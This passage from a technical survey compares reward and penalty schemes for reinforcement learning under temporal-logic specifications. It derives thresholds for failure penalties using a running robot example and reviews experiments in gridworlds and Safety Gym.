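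An experiment on a model called "deferred" shows the difference between this theorem and a learning algorithm with limited numerical precision. The model offers a single choice between two chains of states. The first chain has accepting transitions throughout but ends in a component where the agent can never accept again, so its satisfaction probability is 0. The second has no accepting transitions along the way but ends in a component that accepts forever, so its satisfaction probability is 1. Hahn and colleagues trained an agent for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps at each value of ζ and averaged five experiments. When ζ was close to 0, the agent rated the chains equally and mixed them, for a satisfaction probability of 0.5. As ζ rose, the agent began to distinguish the chains and the probability jumped to 1. Its estimate for the failing chain kept falling and reached the true value of 0 at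 ζ = 0.9999.

If the failing chain has 20 accepting transitions, for instance, its probability of reaching t is 1 − ζ²⁰, which is 0.999999 at ζ = 0.5, 0.18 at ζ = 0.99 and 0.002 at ζ = 0.9999. The second chain is better at all three values, as the theorem requires, but no learner could detect the difference at ζ = 0.5. However, a high ζ makes the reward very rare. At ζ = 0.9999, even an agent that accepts at every step of an 80-step episode reaches t in fewer than 1% of episodes.

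The tests covered 21 models, including both counterexamples to the Rabin rewards. On each counterexample, the agent learned a policy that succeeds with probability 1. A model checker, a program that computes such probabilities exactly from the full model, confirmed the results.

### Reward at every acceptance

Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019), in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, leave the product as it is and derive the reward from the automaton's accepting condition. Their later paper on cautious learning gives such a rule explicitly:

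R = r_p if the next automaton state is in the accepting frontier, and 0 otherwise,

where r_p is positive. The frontier is needed because an automaton may have several accepting sets and require the run to visit each of them infinitely often. It contains the sets that the agent has yet to visit in the current round, and it resets when the round is complete. In the later paper's algorithm, an episode ends once the automaton enters a sink, so failure is again worth 0.

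The 2019 paper states that, in a finite MDP, maximizing this kind of reward is asymptotically equivalent to maximizing the satisfaction probability. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) calls the approach technically flawed and credits a later paper by Hahn's group with showing this. With a constant discount factor, the objection from the second grid seems to apply, because the agent collects more reward by accepting more often. The robot's problem also remains. At γ = 0.99, if every step in *satisfied* gives a reward of r_p, the short route is worth 89.1 r_p and the long route 81.8 r_p.

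Zero reward at failure also does little to limit failures while the agent is learning. When Hasanbeig and colleagues trained agents with this reward and no other protection, 36% of 500 episodes on a slippery grid and 53% of 20,000 episodes of Pacman ended in an unsafe state.

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, make the discount factor depend on the state:

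- R(s) = 1 − γ_B if s is accepting, and 0 otherwise;
- Γ(s) = γ_B if s is accepting, and γ otherwise.

An agent that stays in accepting states forever earns (1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1, so the return has the same scale as a probability. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that every policy's value approaches its satisfaction probability as γ approaches 1, provided that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) approaches 0. Setting 1 − γ_B to the square root of 1 − γ meets this condition. For example, γ = 0.9999 gives γ_B = 0.99. In Voloshin and colleagues' example, these values make action A worth 0.990 times as much as B when B succeeds, so the agent chooses B only if α is above 0.99. With a single discount factor, it would choose B once α was slightly above 1/2.

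The failure state also receives zero reward here, and the guarantee holds only in the limit. A robot that reaches the goal at step t earns γᵗ, the same as with a single reward of 1 on arrival, so it still takes the short route at γ = 0.99. The second discount factor corrects the preference for frequent acceptance, but the robot still prefers to arrive early.

### Discounting only at acceptance

Voloshin and colleagues remove the preference for early arrival by not discounting the time between accepting states at all. They call this eventual discounting. The agent maximizes the expected value of

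Σᵢ Γᵢ · 1[automaton state bᵢ is accepting], with Γᵢ = γ(b₀) γ(b₁) … γ(bᵢ₋₁),

where γ(b) = γ if b is accepting and 1 otherwise. A failed run collects nothing more, and neither does a run that stays in *pending*. After multiplication by 1 − γ, a run that accepts forever scores 1 and a run that accepts k times and never again scores 1 − γᵏ. The robot's failed runs never accept, so the long route is worth exactly 1, the short route 0.9 and waiting 0, for any γ below 1. As in the scheme with the extra state, it takes the long route without a penalty.

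When γ = ζ, the score 1 − γᵏ equals 1 − ζᵏ, the probability of having reached the extra state t after k accepting transitions. The two schemes then give a run the same value, apart from whether they count accepting states or transitions. The scheme with ζ ends runs at random, while the one with γ shrinks later rewards. Bozkurt and colleagues' reward gives the same score when γ is 1 and γ_B replaces ζ.

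Voloshin and colleagues' guarantee holds at a fixed discount factor γ. Let m be the largest expected number of accepting visits that any policy makes on runs that violate the formula. The policy that maximizes the return then satisfies the formula with a probability at most 2m log(1/γ) below the best possible. If m = 20, a γ of 0.99875 keeps this probability within five percentage points of the best possible.

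The bound is not very informative when agents can succeed for a long time before they fail. For example, if the task is to alternate forever between a red and a yellow zone without touching a blue one, some policies may complete thousands of rounds before they hit the blue zone. At γ = 0.999, a run that fails after 5,000 accepting visits scores 0.993, almost as much as one that never fails, so even a permanent failure barely lowers the reward if it happens late. If there are infinitely many policies, m may be infinite. Voloshin and colleagues reply that computers have finite precision and can therefore represent only finitely many policies. This makes m finite but not necessarily small, and the required γ could be too close to 1 for learning to be practical.

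Rewards are also sparse, because the agent gets no signal until the automaton accepts. Voloshin and colleagues address this with a method that also uses experience gathered after a failure. Because the automaton is fully known, the program can take any observed move from s to s′, calculate what the automaton would have done from each of its states, and store one record for each. When the robot walks out of the hazard cell after a failure, the program also records the move as if the automaton had been in *pending*, which teaches the robot about routes it can use in later episodes. The method clearly sped up learning in every environment they tested except a driving simulator. In the continuous environments, they judged success by looking at the trajectories, because the satisfaction probability is hard to compute there.

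A zero reward at failure may not be enough to steer an algorithm away from it when the discount factor there is 1. Learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which sets a state's value to its reward plus the discounted average value of the next states. With a discount factor γ below 1, the equation for a failure state is V = γV, whose only solution is 0. Without discounting, it becomes V = V, which any number satisfies. Xuan and colleagues illustrate this with three states. From the first, one action leads to an accepting state and the other to a non-accepting state, and both of those states loop forever. The accepting state has value 1, but any value for the non-accepting state satisfies the equation. If the algorithm settles on 2, it will choose the action that leads to permanent failure.

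Xuan and colleagues prove that the true values are the equation's only solution if the discount outside accepting states is below 1, or if the algorithm fixes the value at 0 in every set of non-accepting states that the policy never leaves. Ending the episode at failure fixes the value of *failed* at 0. But a robot that waits at the start forever also stays in such a set, and the program can't end the run there, because the robot could still set off. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the return of each action and updates it from the best estimate in the next state. Bozkurt and colleagues point out that if all estimates start at 1 and there is no discount, the algorithm can never lower any of them. Waiting would then look as good to the robot as the long route. Starting with high estimates, as some designers do to encourage exploration, would therefore be a mistake in this setting.

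### A penalty on entry

Some researchers do charge for failure explicitly. In Taheri and Aksaray (2025), *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments*, a robot knows how it moves but has only probabilistic beliefs about which labels the cells of its map have. It plans with these beliefs and plans again when its sensors contradict them. The specifications are of the kind that a finite run can satisfy, such as ¬h U g, and the automaton has a "trash" state for violations. With a cost β > 0 per step, the reward for a transition is

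- −β/(1 − γ) if it enters the trash state from outside;
- 0 if it starts in an accepting or trash state;
- −β otherwise.

The first number is the discounted total of a penalty of β at every step, forever. A run that fails at any step therefore has the same return as a run that never finishes, −β/(1 − γ), and a run that succeeds always has a higher return. This removes the agent's incentive to fail early to avoid further step penalties.

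With this penalty, policies rank exactly as they would with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, even though at γ = 0.99 the penalty equals that of 100 steps. A run that succeeds after n steps has a return of −β/(1 − γ) + γⁿβ/(1 − γ), and every other run has only the first term. The expected return is a constant plus a positive multiple of the expected value of γⁿ, with unsuccessful runs counted as 0. With β = 1 and γ = 0.99, the expected return is −10.9 for the short route, −18.2 for the long route, and −100 for both waiting and walking into the hazard. The robot takes the short route, as it did when failure had no penalty. Changing β doesn't help because it rescales all returns equally, although a designer could choose a larger entry penalty separately.

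Taheri and Aksaray nevertheless prove that their robot never enters the trash state and always completes its task. The proof makes strong assumptions, namely that the robot's moves are deterministic, that its sensors correctly read the labels of all adjacent cells, and that a policy with some chance of success exists at every moment. The robot therefore always knows which moves are certain to enter the trash state. Each such move is worth exactly −β/(1 − γ), and some alternative is worth more. The argument no longer applies if the robot can slip, as on the short route.

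Their main comparison doesn't test the penalty. The task was to find a pick-up point and then a delivery point, with no forbidden cells, so no run could violate it irreversibly. The robot completed the task on all 500 generated maps, in 9.75 steps on average, while an earlier method that never revised its beliefs succeeded on only 139. The evidence on avoidance consists of one simulated mission on a five-by-five grid and demonstrations with a small drone.

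### Average reward and resets

Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, study agents that learn in one unending run. They argue that discounting suits such agents poorly because it favours the near future, so they maximize the average reward per step instead. They restrict the specifications to absolute liveness properties, which remain true when any finite sequence of labels is put in front of a satisfying run. These properties, which include GF a and FG a, have no bad prefixes, so irreversible failure cannot occur.

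The automaton can still get stuck, for example when the agent jumps too early under FG a. This is a technical obstacle, because the convergence proofs for average-reward learning typically require that the agent can get from any state to any other. Kazemi and colleagues therefore add a reset action that returns the automaton to its initial state and leaves the environment unchanged. Their reward is

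ρ = c for a reset, 1 for an accepting transition, and 0 otherwise,

where c is negative. They also describe "hard resets", which automatically send the automaton back to the start, with reward c, from any state that can no longer reach an accepting transition. A stuck automaton therefore leads to a penalty and a second chance.

The penalty c must be negative enough to stop the agent from resetting infinitely often. For policies that reset infinitely often and choose actions from the current product state alone, p_min is a lower bound on the long-run share of steps that are resets. If c is below −1/p_min, the penalties outweigh all the reward these policies could get from accepting transitions, so their average reward is negative. A policy that resets only finitely often has an average reward of at least 0. If resets could be as rare as one step in 50, c would have to be below −50.

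This scheme rewards each accepting transition, the kind of reward that misled the agent in the second grid. It is safe here because Kazemi and colleagues also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. Under that assumption, either the best policy satisfies an absolute liveness formula with probability 1 or no policy can satisfy it at all. The agent therefore never has to choose between frequent acceptance and a lower risk of failure, which the trap in the second grid forced it to do.

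For the same reason, the method can't handle the robot's instruction. A reset after the hazard would return the automaton to *pending*, and a later visit to the goal would count as success. Kazemi and colleagues suggest replacing a formula φ that doesn't qualify with F φ, "eventually φ". But this would remove the prohibition, because F(¬h U g) is equivalent to F g. The formula ¬h U g is true whenever the robot is at the goal, whatever happened earlier.

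### What the designer still has to choose

Several of these guarantees require a parameter to be close enough to its limit, and how close depends on the environment. The threshold for ζ depends on δ and f_max, the bound for eventual discounting on m, and the reset penalty on p_min. These quantities all depend on transition probabilities that a model-free agent doesn't know. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, makes this criticism of existing methods with optimality guarantees and adds that they need impractically large amounts of experience. *Mungojerrie* (2021), which describes the software from Hahn and colleagues' experiments, lists reward schemes from five earlier papers. It warns that one of them, apparently the Rabin scheme, may produce suboptimal policies, and states that under each of the others, a policy that maximizes return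 also maximizes the probability of satisfying the specification.

| Scheme | Reward at failure | Guarantee | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadigh and colleagues | −R₋ per step if the automaton marks the loop as bad, otherwise 0 | None in general, because of the two counterexamples | Rabin pair, R₋/R₊, γ |
| Hahn and colleagues | 0 | Optimal for ζ above a threshold, or for any ζ if probability 1 is achievable | ζ |
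| Hasanbeig and colleagues | 0, and the episode ends | Asserted for finite MDPs, but disputed | r_p, γ |
| Bozkurt and colleagues | 0 | Values approach satisfaction probabilities as γ approaches 1 | γ, γ_B |
| Voloshin and colleagues | 0 | Loss of at most 2m log(1/γ) | γ |
| Taheri and Aksaray | −β/(1 − γ) once, then 0 | Success without failure, if moves are deterministic, adjacent labels are visible and success stays possible | γ (β only sets the scale) |
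| Kazemi and colleagues | c per reset | Optimal for c below a threshold, but only for formulas without bad prefixes | c |

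## How large must a penalty for failure be?

An explicit penalty can undo the preference for risk that discounting creates, if it is large enough. Suppose the agent loses p once, on entering *failed*. For a policy π, let G(π) be the expected return from all other rewards. Let F(π) be its discounted failure, the expected value of γᵗ, where t is the step at which the run fails, counting 0 for runs that never fail. The total return is then G(π) − p·F(π), and the agent prefers a safe policy σ to a risky policy ρ when

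p · [F(ρ) − F(σ)] > G(ρ) − G(σ).

In words, the penalty times the difference in failure must exceed what the risky policy gains otherwise.

With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 for success, the short route is worth 0.073 more than the long one before any penalty (0.891 against 0.818). The discounted probability of failure is 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 on the short route and 0 on the long one. The robot therefore takes the long route if the penalty exceeds 0.073/0.099, or about 0.74, which is less than the reward for success.

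Changing the rewards can change the threshold greatly, even when the map and the specification stay the same. Suppose each move has a reward of −1, there is no discounting, and the move into the hazard has a reward of −p instead. The short route then has an expected return of −0.9 − 0.1p and the long route −20, so p must exceed 191 for the long route to be better. Without the penalty term, the long route's return is 19.1 lower. Since only a tenth of the runs on the short route enter the hazard, the penalty must be more than ten times that difference.

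To find the exact threshold in a new environment, a designer would have to compare the best safe policy with the best risky one, which the learning algorithm has yet to find. Published bounds avoid this by using worst-case values in the inequality. They replace the gain with the largest one that the range of rewards allows, and the difference in failure with the smallest one that the environment allows. That difference can be small because failure is unlikely or because it comes long after the decision that caused it.

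### Failures that come late

Thomas and colleagues deal with late failure in deterministic environments. Their agent can never leave an unsafe state and loses C on every step it spends there. Under their assumption that a violation follows at most H steps after the agent enters an irrecoverable state, they compare two returns:

- An unsafe action earns at most r_max per step for H steps and then loses C forever, which adds up to [r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ]/(1 − γ).
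- A safe action leads to a state from which the agent can avoid violations forever, so it is worth at least r_min/(1 − γ).

The second exceeds the first if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

Above this bound, the best policy chooses a safe action wherever one exists. The formula also accounts for the survival bias that comes from adding a constant to every reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, C must exceed 0.106. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the bound rises by 1, to 1.106, which keeps failure as unattractive as before.

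*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) uses viability theory, a branch of control mathematics, to derive a similar bound for a one-off penalty. The theory centres on the viability kernel, the set of all states from which some policy avoids failure forever. In a deterministic environment, every state outside the kernel is either a failure or irrecoverable. The start cell belongs to the kernel because the robot can wait there. The locked room with neither goal nor hazard also belongs to it, because viability concerns only failure.

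Massiani and colleagues assume that failure follows within T steps of leaving the kernel. Outside it, the agent can collect at most some reward R per step before paying p, so the value there is at most

R(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) − pγᵀ,

and the designer can push this as low as desired by raising p. Inside the kernel, the agent can always fall back on the best policy that never fails, whose value doesn't depend on p. At some finite penalty, leaving the kernel must therefore become worse than staying. A sufficient value is

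p* = [R(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + ΔR/γ − V_min]/γᵀ,

where ΔR is the largest immediate advantage of an action that leaves the kernel over one that stays, and V_min is the lowest value that the best never-failing policy has anywhere in the kernel. For rewards between 0 and 1, the worst case is R = ΔR = 1 and V_min = 0. A loss of C on every step is equivalent to a single loss of C/(1 − γ), which makes the two bounds comparable.

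| γ | Steps to failure | Thomas and colleagues, per step | The same as a single penalty | Massiani and colleagues, single penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.106 | 10.6 | 12.7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.73 | 173 | 177 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 37,600 | 376,000 | 418,000 |

Part of the gap between the last two columns comes from a counting error. If an unsafe action leads to an irrecoverable state, the H steps begin only after that action, so the agent can collect H + 1 rewards before the violation, and the exponent in the first bound should be H + 1. This changes 0.106 to 0.117. The difference matters little in practice, but an agent with a penalty between the two values could still prefer the unsafe action. The formula of Massiani and colleagues includes the extra step and also allows for a reward in the failure state.

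In both formulas, the required penalty grows exponentially with the time to failure. It grows tenfold for about every 22 additional steps at γ = 0.9, and for about every 229 at γ = 0.99. If the car can avoid hitting the pedestrian only by braking at least 100 steps ahead, and γ is 0.9, discounting leaves only 0.003% of the penalty at the last step where braking would work.

In a continuous-time example from Massiani and colleagues, a robot on a shelf loses 1 per second until it reaches the far end, five seconds away. It can also drive off the near edge, earning 1 per second as it falls and breaking when it lands. The return multiplies a reward at time t by e^(−t/τ), so a smaller τ gives later rewards less weight. If the fall lasts one second, their formula gives a penalty threshold of 59 for τ = 0.2 and 4.4 for τ = 1. With τ = 1 and a five-second fall, the threshold is 295.

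Looking further ahead doesn't always lower the threshold. With a one-second fall, the threshold rises again to 5.4 at τ = 10 and approaches 6 as discounting disappears, because the five seconds of negative reward that the agent could avoid by falling then count in full. The limit of 6 is the 5 it avoids plus the 1 it earns during the fall.

Massiani and colleagues conclude that if one doomed state leads to another, the designer should penalise the first. A penalty tied to the automaton often can't do this, because the automaton is still in its *pending* state when the robot is on the sheet ice and already doomed.

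The task reward also affects the threshold. Positive rewards outside the kernel and negative rewards inside it tend to raise the required penalty, because they increase the return from doomed states or reduce the return from safe ones. Positive rewards inside the kernel and negative rewards outside it never raise the required penalty. If the only reward is for completing a task that keeps the agent inside the kernel, any penalty above zero is enough. In a simulated satellite, two denser rewards of ordinary size raised the threshold above 100.

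A bounded time to failure is a mild assumption for a finite deterministic product. A run through irrecoverable states can't visit the same one twice, since it could then repeat the loop forever and never fail. Failure therefore comes within as many steps as there are irrecoverable states. Continuous models can violate the assumption. In the system ẋ = x, a point starting at distance ε from zero needs ln(1/ε) seconds to reach 1, so the time to failure grows without bound as ε shrinks. Massiani and colleagues reply that real systems often don't match such predictions and tend to fail in bounded time.

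Penalties can also be used to find the kernel. If the task reward is 0 everywhere and the penalty for failure is 1, the best achievable value is 0 inside the kernel and negative outside it. With random transitions, this value is the negative of a discounted version of the minimum failure probability m. Long delays before failure are a problem here too, because at γ = 0.9 a state that is certain to fail in 100 steps has a value of about −0.00003, which a neural network could hardly distinguish from 0.

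All these calculations use the true dynamics, which a learning agent has to estimate. Thomas and colleagues extend their result to a model that returns a set of possible next states, provided that the set always contains the true one. The agent gives each action a pessimistic value by assuming the worst next state in the set. If some action has a pessimistic value of at least r_min/(1 − γ), the action with the highest pessimistic value is safe, because every unsafe action has a value below that threshold once C exceeds the bound. In unfamiliar states, the set may be so large that no action reaches the threshold.

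Their working algorithm is less strict. It averages over several learned models, because using the worst case limited exploration, and it recomputes C from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) adapts the same argument to agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded runs. It uses the lowest and highest rewards within the H steps.

### Failures that are unlikely

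In these derivations an unsafe action always ends in failure, but the robot's short route may not. If the hazard occurs with probability ε, the penalty must exceed (1 − ε − γ¹⁹)/ε. At γ = 0.99 this is 0.74 for a risk of one in ten, 16.4 for one in a hundred and 173 for one in a thousand. When the hazard is less likely, fewer runs incur the penalty, so it must be larger to make the robot avoid the hazard altogether. A bound that depends only on the rewards, the discount factor and the time to failure leaves out this effect.

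*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adapts a deterministic result to random transitions by scaling the reward to the lowest probability of any path of length n. This lowest probability is at least bⁿ, where b is the smallest nonzero transition probability. Using bⁿ as the estimate is safe, but it can be far below the true value. For the robot, b = 0.1 and n = 20 give an estimate of 10⁻²⁰, while the least likely path through the map has a probability of 0.1. A penalty based on the estimate would be 10¹⁹ times as large as one based on the true value.

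A tighter approach uses two properties of the environment, its diameter D and what Nangue Tasse and colleagues call its controllability. Writing K for the latter, to keep it apart from the per-step penalty C, their "Minmax penalty" gives every transition into an unsafe end state a reward of

(R_min − R_max) · D/K,

where R_min and R_max bound the task rewards. The diameter is the longest expected time to an end state under any policy that is sure to reach one. The proof works if K is at most the smallest non-zero difference between the failure probabilities of two policies from the same state. A risky policy then earns at most R_max·D before it ends and a safer one at least R_min·D. The risky policy's gain is therefore at most (R_max − R_min)·D, and dividing by K gives a sufficient penalty.

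This argument has conditions that are easy to miss:

- The policies must be deterministic, because mixing two routes at random can make the difference in failure as small as one likes.
- The range of rewards must include 0. If every move costs 1 and the designer sets both R_min and R_max to −1, the formula gives no penalty at all, although the robot needs one of 191.
- K must measure a difference between policies. If it were the lowest chance of reaching the goal safely, it would be 0.9 for the robot, and the penalty of about 22 would leave the short route more attractive.

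With rewards from −1 to 0, D = 20 and K = 0.1, the formula gives −200. The true threshold is −191, so the bound is correct and close. They differ because the formula assumes the worst case, in which the risky policy's successful runs have a return of 0, whereas successful runs on the short route have a return of −1.

According to the second half of the original theorem, any weaker penalty makes the best policy unsafe, regardless of the task rewards. The running example contradicts this. With a reward of −195 for the hazard, the short route is worth −20.4 and the long one −20, so the robot takes the long route. If moves give a reward of 0 and reaching the goal gives 1, the formula again gives −200, but without discounting, the robot takes the long route even with no penalty.

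In 2024, Nangue Tasse and colleagues replaced the exact formula with a lower and an upper bound. They defined the Minmax penalty as the smallest one that makes the best policy safe "regardless of task rewards", and stated that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. For the robot's map, the Minmax penalty is −200. If the designer sets a reward of −1 for each move on the long route and 0 for each move on the short route, the robot will take the short route under any weaker penalty. A penalty weaker than the formula's value can therefore be unsafe for some task rewards but safe for others.

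*An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that uses neither quantity. The agent records the lowest and highest of its estimated state values and uses the difference as the penalty. The rule requires no extra tuning and works with any base algorithm, but on the robot's map its penalty can be far too small. If the estimates converge to the exact values, they range from about −20 to 0, so the penalty is about 20. The short route is then worth −2.9, and the robot takes it. The estimates may spread wider during training and produce a larger penalty, but they would need to span almost ten times the true range for the penalty to reach 191. The difference in failure probability, which determines the 191, affects the rule's penalty only indirectly.

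### When some risk is unavoidable

A large enough penalty rules out failure only if some policy can avoid it. *The Weakest Link* (2026), which applies penalties to the training of language models, considers a penalty n that grows without limit. Raising n can never increase the best achievable value. If that value stays finite in the limit, the best policy must have zero probability of failure, since with any positive probability its value would keep falling as n grows. The best achievable value stays finite if some policy satisfies the constraint with a finite expected return. If no such policy exists, every policy's value falls to minus infinity, which the paper treats as a sign that the constraint can't be met.

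At any finite penalty, however, the agent still has to choose among risky policies, and discounting can make it choose one that fails more often. As p grows, the choice depends less on other rewards and more on F, which gives less weight to later failures. Suppose a robot must choose between a 10% risk of failure on the first step and a 12% risk on the thirtieth. At γ = 0.99, F is 0.099 for the first option and 0.089 for the second, so with a large penalty the agent chooses the second. Raising p strengthens this preference, whereas without discounting the agent would choose the first.

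An agent's own randomness can also make risk unavoidable. Many algorithms add a bonus, weighted by α, for unpredictable actions so that the agent keeps exploring. The best policy then gives every action a positive probability, including unsafe ones. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) shows that a sufficiently large penalty gives exact safety when α = 0. When α is positive, it gives only what the paper calls δ-safety. Raising the penalty can make the tolerance δ as small as desired, but never zero.

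For example, if a safe action's value exceeds an unsafe one's by 5α and these are the only two actions, the agent picks the unsafe one with a probability of 0.7%. Over 100 such choices, the agent picks the unsafe action at least once in about half of all runs. Thomas and colleagues build their algorithm on soft actor-critic, a method of this kind, so their lemma about the best policy doesn't apply exactly to the policy they train.

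### When avoiding failure replaces the goal

Without the long route, the robot can take the short route or wait. Waiting is worth 0, and the short route is worth γ(0.9 − 0.1p) with a reward of 1 for success. Once p exceeds 9, the robot waits forever. Its failure probability drops from 0.1 to 0, which would look like an improvement to a designer who monitored only failures, but its satisfaction probability also drops from 0.9 to 0 because ¬h U g requires it to reach the goal.

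Without discounting, a reward of 1 for success and −p for failure makes the agent maximise

P(success) − p · P(failure).

If every run ends in success or failure, P(failure) = 1 − P(success), and the expression equals (1 + p)·P(success) − p. Any penalty, including zero, then ranks policies by their satisfaction probability. If runs can also stay in *pending* forever, the agent attempts the task only when the odds of success are better than p to 1. For the short route, the odds are 9 to 1. A penalty of 99 means that the robot should do nothing rather than accept odds worse than 99 to 1, which may be sensible for a surgical robot but is not part of the formula.

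Under the weak version, ¬h W g, waiting counts as success, so minimising failure is the same as maximising satisfaction. The penalty alone is then a suitable reward, apart from the effects of discounting. Whether a very large penalty is appropriate therefore depends on which of the two formulas is used.

A negative reward for each step makes waiting less attractive, so the penalty must be larger before the robot gives up. In the last two rows of the table, as before, −p replaces the per-step reward when the robot moves into the hazard.

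| Other rewards | p needed to prefer the long route | p above which the robot waits if the long route is closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for success, γ = 0.99 | 0.74 | 9 |
| 1 for success, γ = 1 | None needed | 9 |
| −1 per move, γ = 0.99 | 173 | 991 |
| −1 per move, γ = 1 | 191 | Never waits |

The last row matches the setting of Nangue Tasse and colleagues, who consider only tasks in which the best policy always reaches an end state. In that setting, waiting forever gives a total reward of minus infinity, so the robot attempts the short route however large the penalty is.

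The third row shows the tradeoff in Taheri and Aksaray's choice of penalty, which is 100 for a step cost of 1. They prove that, when failing and waiting forever have the same return, a policy has some chance of success from every unfinished state exactly when its return from each of those states is above −β/(1 − γ). With this penalty, even a 5% chance of success is better than waiting, but the robot does not take the long route. If the designer raises the penalty to 174, the robot takes the long route where there is one, but no longer attempts a one-step gamble with a 5% chance of success, because the gamble has a return of about −165 and waiting has a return of −100.

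These results are consistent with the claim by Massiani and colleagues that "larger penalties do not harm optimality", because they define an optimal policy as one with the highest return among policies that never fail. On the map without a long route, waiting is the only policy that never fails, so it is optimal by that definition, and every penalty above 9 produces it. Their theorem does not cover policies that accept some risk in order to succeed.

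In the deterministic environments that the theorem covers, the agent never has to weigh a chance of success against a risk of failure. From a given start, a deterministic policy succeeds, fails or stays pending, so one that succeeds has no risk of failure. If only success is rewarded, the agent succeeds whenever it can, whatever the penalty. Pursuing success conflicts with avoiding failure when the agent must risk failing in order to succeed.

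Massiani and colleagues expect their results to extend to random environments if the kernel contains only states from which the agent can avoid failure despite the randomness. They add that if the kernel is empty, penalties probably do harm and a limit on risk would be a better definition of safety. But the robot's start cell belongs to the kernel even when the long route is closed, because waiting there is safe. A penalty can therefore drastically lower the probability of satisfying the specification even where a safe policy exists, if that policy doesn't lead to the goal.

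Agents can also avoid failure without making progress, even when the best policy would reach the goal. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) gives an example in which an agent had no information about each state's risk. It learned uniformly low values, soon stopped exploring, and moved back and forth between two states, avoiding failure but never reaching the goal. No penalty threshold derived for the best policy prevents this, because the agent hasn't learned that policy.

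When an environment contains both kinds of situation, there may be no penalty that works for both. Suppose the robot starts half of its runs where it can choose between a one-step route with a 1% risk and a safe route of 20 steps. In the other half, the only way to the goal is the original short route with its 10% risk. With a reward of 1 for success and γ = 0.99, the penalty must be above 16.4 for the robot to choose the safe route in the first case, but below 9 for it to attempt the task in the second. At γ = 0.999, the first threshold falls to 0.88, and any penalty between 0.88 and 9 gives the highest satisfaction probability in both cases.

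## What do experiments show when the size of the penalty changes?

The thresholds above describe the best policy, but an agent has to learn that policy from experience. Even when the penalty is large enough to make the long route best, the robot may keep taking the short one because its value estimates are wrong or it has stopped exploring. The two most direct tests of penalty size are from 2022 and 2023. Studies from 2025 and 2026 also vary the penalty, but mostly as a secondary check on another method.

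### Fixed penalties in a lava gridworld

Nangue Tasse and colleagues built a small grid where an agent must walk around a wall to a goal and stay out of a lava cell. Each step gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal gives 1. With probability 0.25, a random action replaces the one the agent chose. The goal and the lava both end the episode, so the task amounts to ¬lava U goal, which has the same form as the robot's formula. The agents used Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1 and explored with a random action one time in ten. According to the text, training lasted 10,000 episodes and results were averaged over 70 runs, but the learning curves extend to 100,000 episodes.

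Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the reward for entering the lava from 0 to −5. For each value, they measured how often the final policy failed, how long its episodes lasted, and how many steps the agent needed to settle on it. With small penalties, the agent settled on unsafe policies that ended episodes early by entering the lava, while large penalties made it take longer to settle. A designer who looked only at episode length could have mistaken the early failures for efficient routes.

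No penalty could remove the failures completely, because the agent starts next to the lava and may slip into it.

### A penalty that the agent estimates

The same paper already contains a version of the group's later rule, which sets the penalty from the gap between the highest and lowest value estimates. The program keeps four running records, all starting at 0: the lowest and highest rewards so far, R_min and R_max, and the lowest and highest estimated state values, V_min and V_max. It also keeps V_min no higher than R_min and V_max no lower than R_max. After every move it computes

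P = min(R_min, V_min − V_max),

and if the move entered an unsafe state, the agent learns from P instead of the original reward. The formula is the Minmax bound with the extreme values in place of reward times diameter, and with the controllability set to 1, its value in a deterministic environment.

In the lava grid, the first success raises V_max to at least 1 and the step cost keeps V_min at or below −0.1, so the penalty is at least 1.1 from then on. The learned penalties stayed roughly between 1.25 and 2.75. They were smallest without slipping and grew as the slip probability rose to 0.25 and 0.5.

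The growth comes from a feedback loop, since each failure lowers the value estimates that determine the next penalty. Suppose the state with the lowest value is one where the agent fails with probability q whatever it does, and otherwise continues with value x. Without discounting, its value is qP + (1 − q)x. Substituting this for V_min and solving for P gives

P = x − V_max/(1 − q).

If x and V_max are both 1, the penalty settles at 1 for q = 0.5, at 9 for q = 0.9 and at 99 for q = 0.99. For q = 1 it never settles, because each time the estimate catches up with the penalty, the penalty grows by another V_max. A robot that kept sliding across the sheet ice would raise its penalty for as long as training lasted. The penalty can never shrink because the program stores running extremes, so a single badly overestimated value permanently affects it.

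### The learned penalty on a simulated robot

Nangue Tasse and colleagues then tested the algorithm in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. In PointGoal1, a robot drives across a plane toward a goal, which moves when the robot reaches it. The robot earns reward for progress toward the goal and for reaching it. In their PointGoal1-Hard version, the first collision ends the episode with a reward of −1. They trained each method ten times, with episodes of at most 1,000 steps.

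The four methods were plain TRPO, TRPO with the learned penalty, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO. All build on or resemble TRPO, which limits how far each update can change the policy. TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO maximise reward under a limit on expected cost, here the number of collisions. The learned penalty greatly reduced the failure rate, while the other three methods had higher returns but kept colliding. The paper attributes the learned penalty's lower return to the reward for moving toward the goal, which makes detours unattractive.

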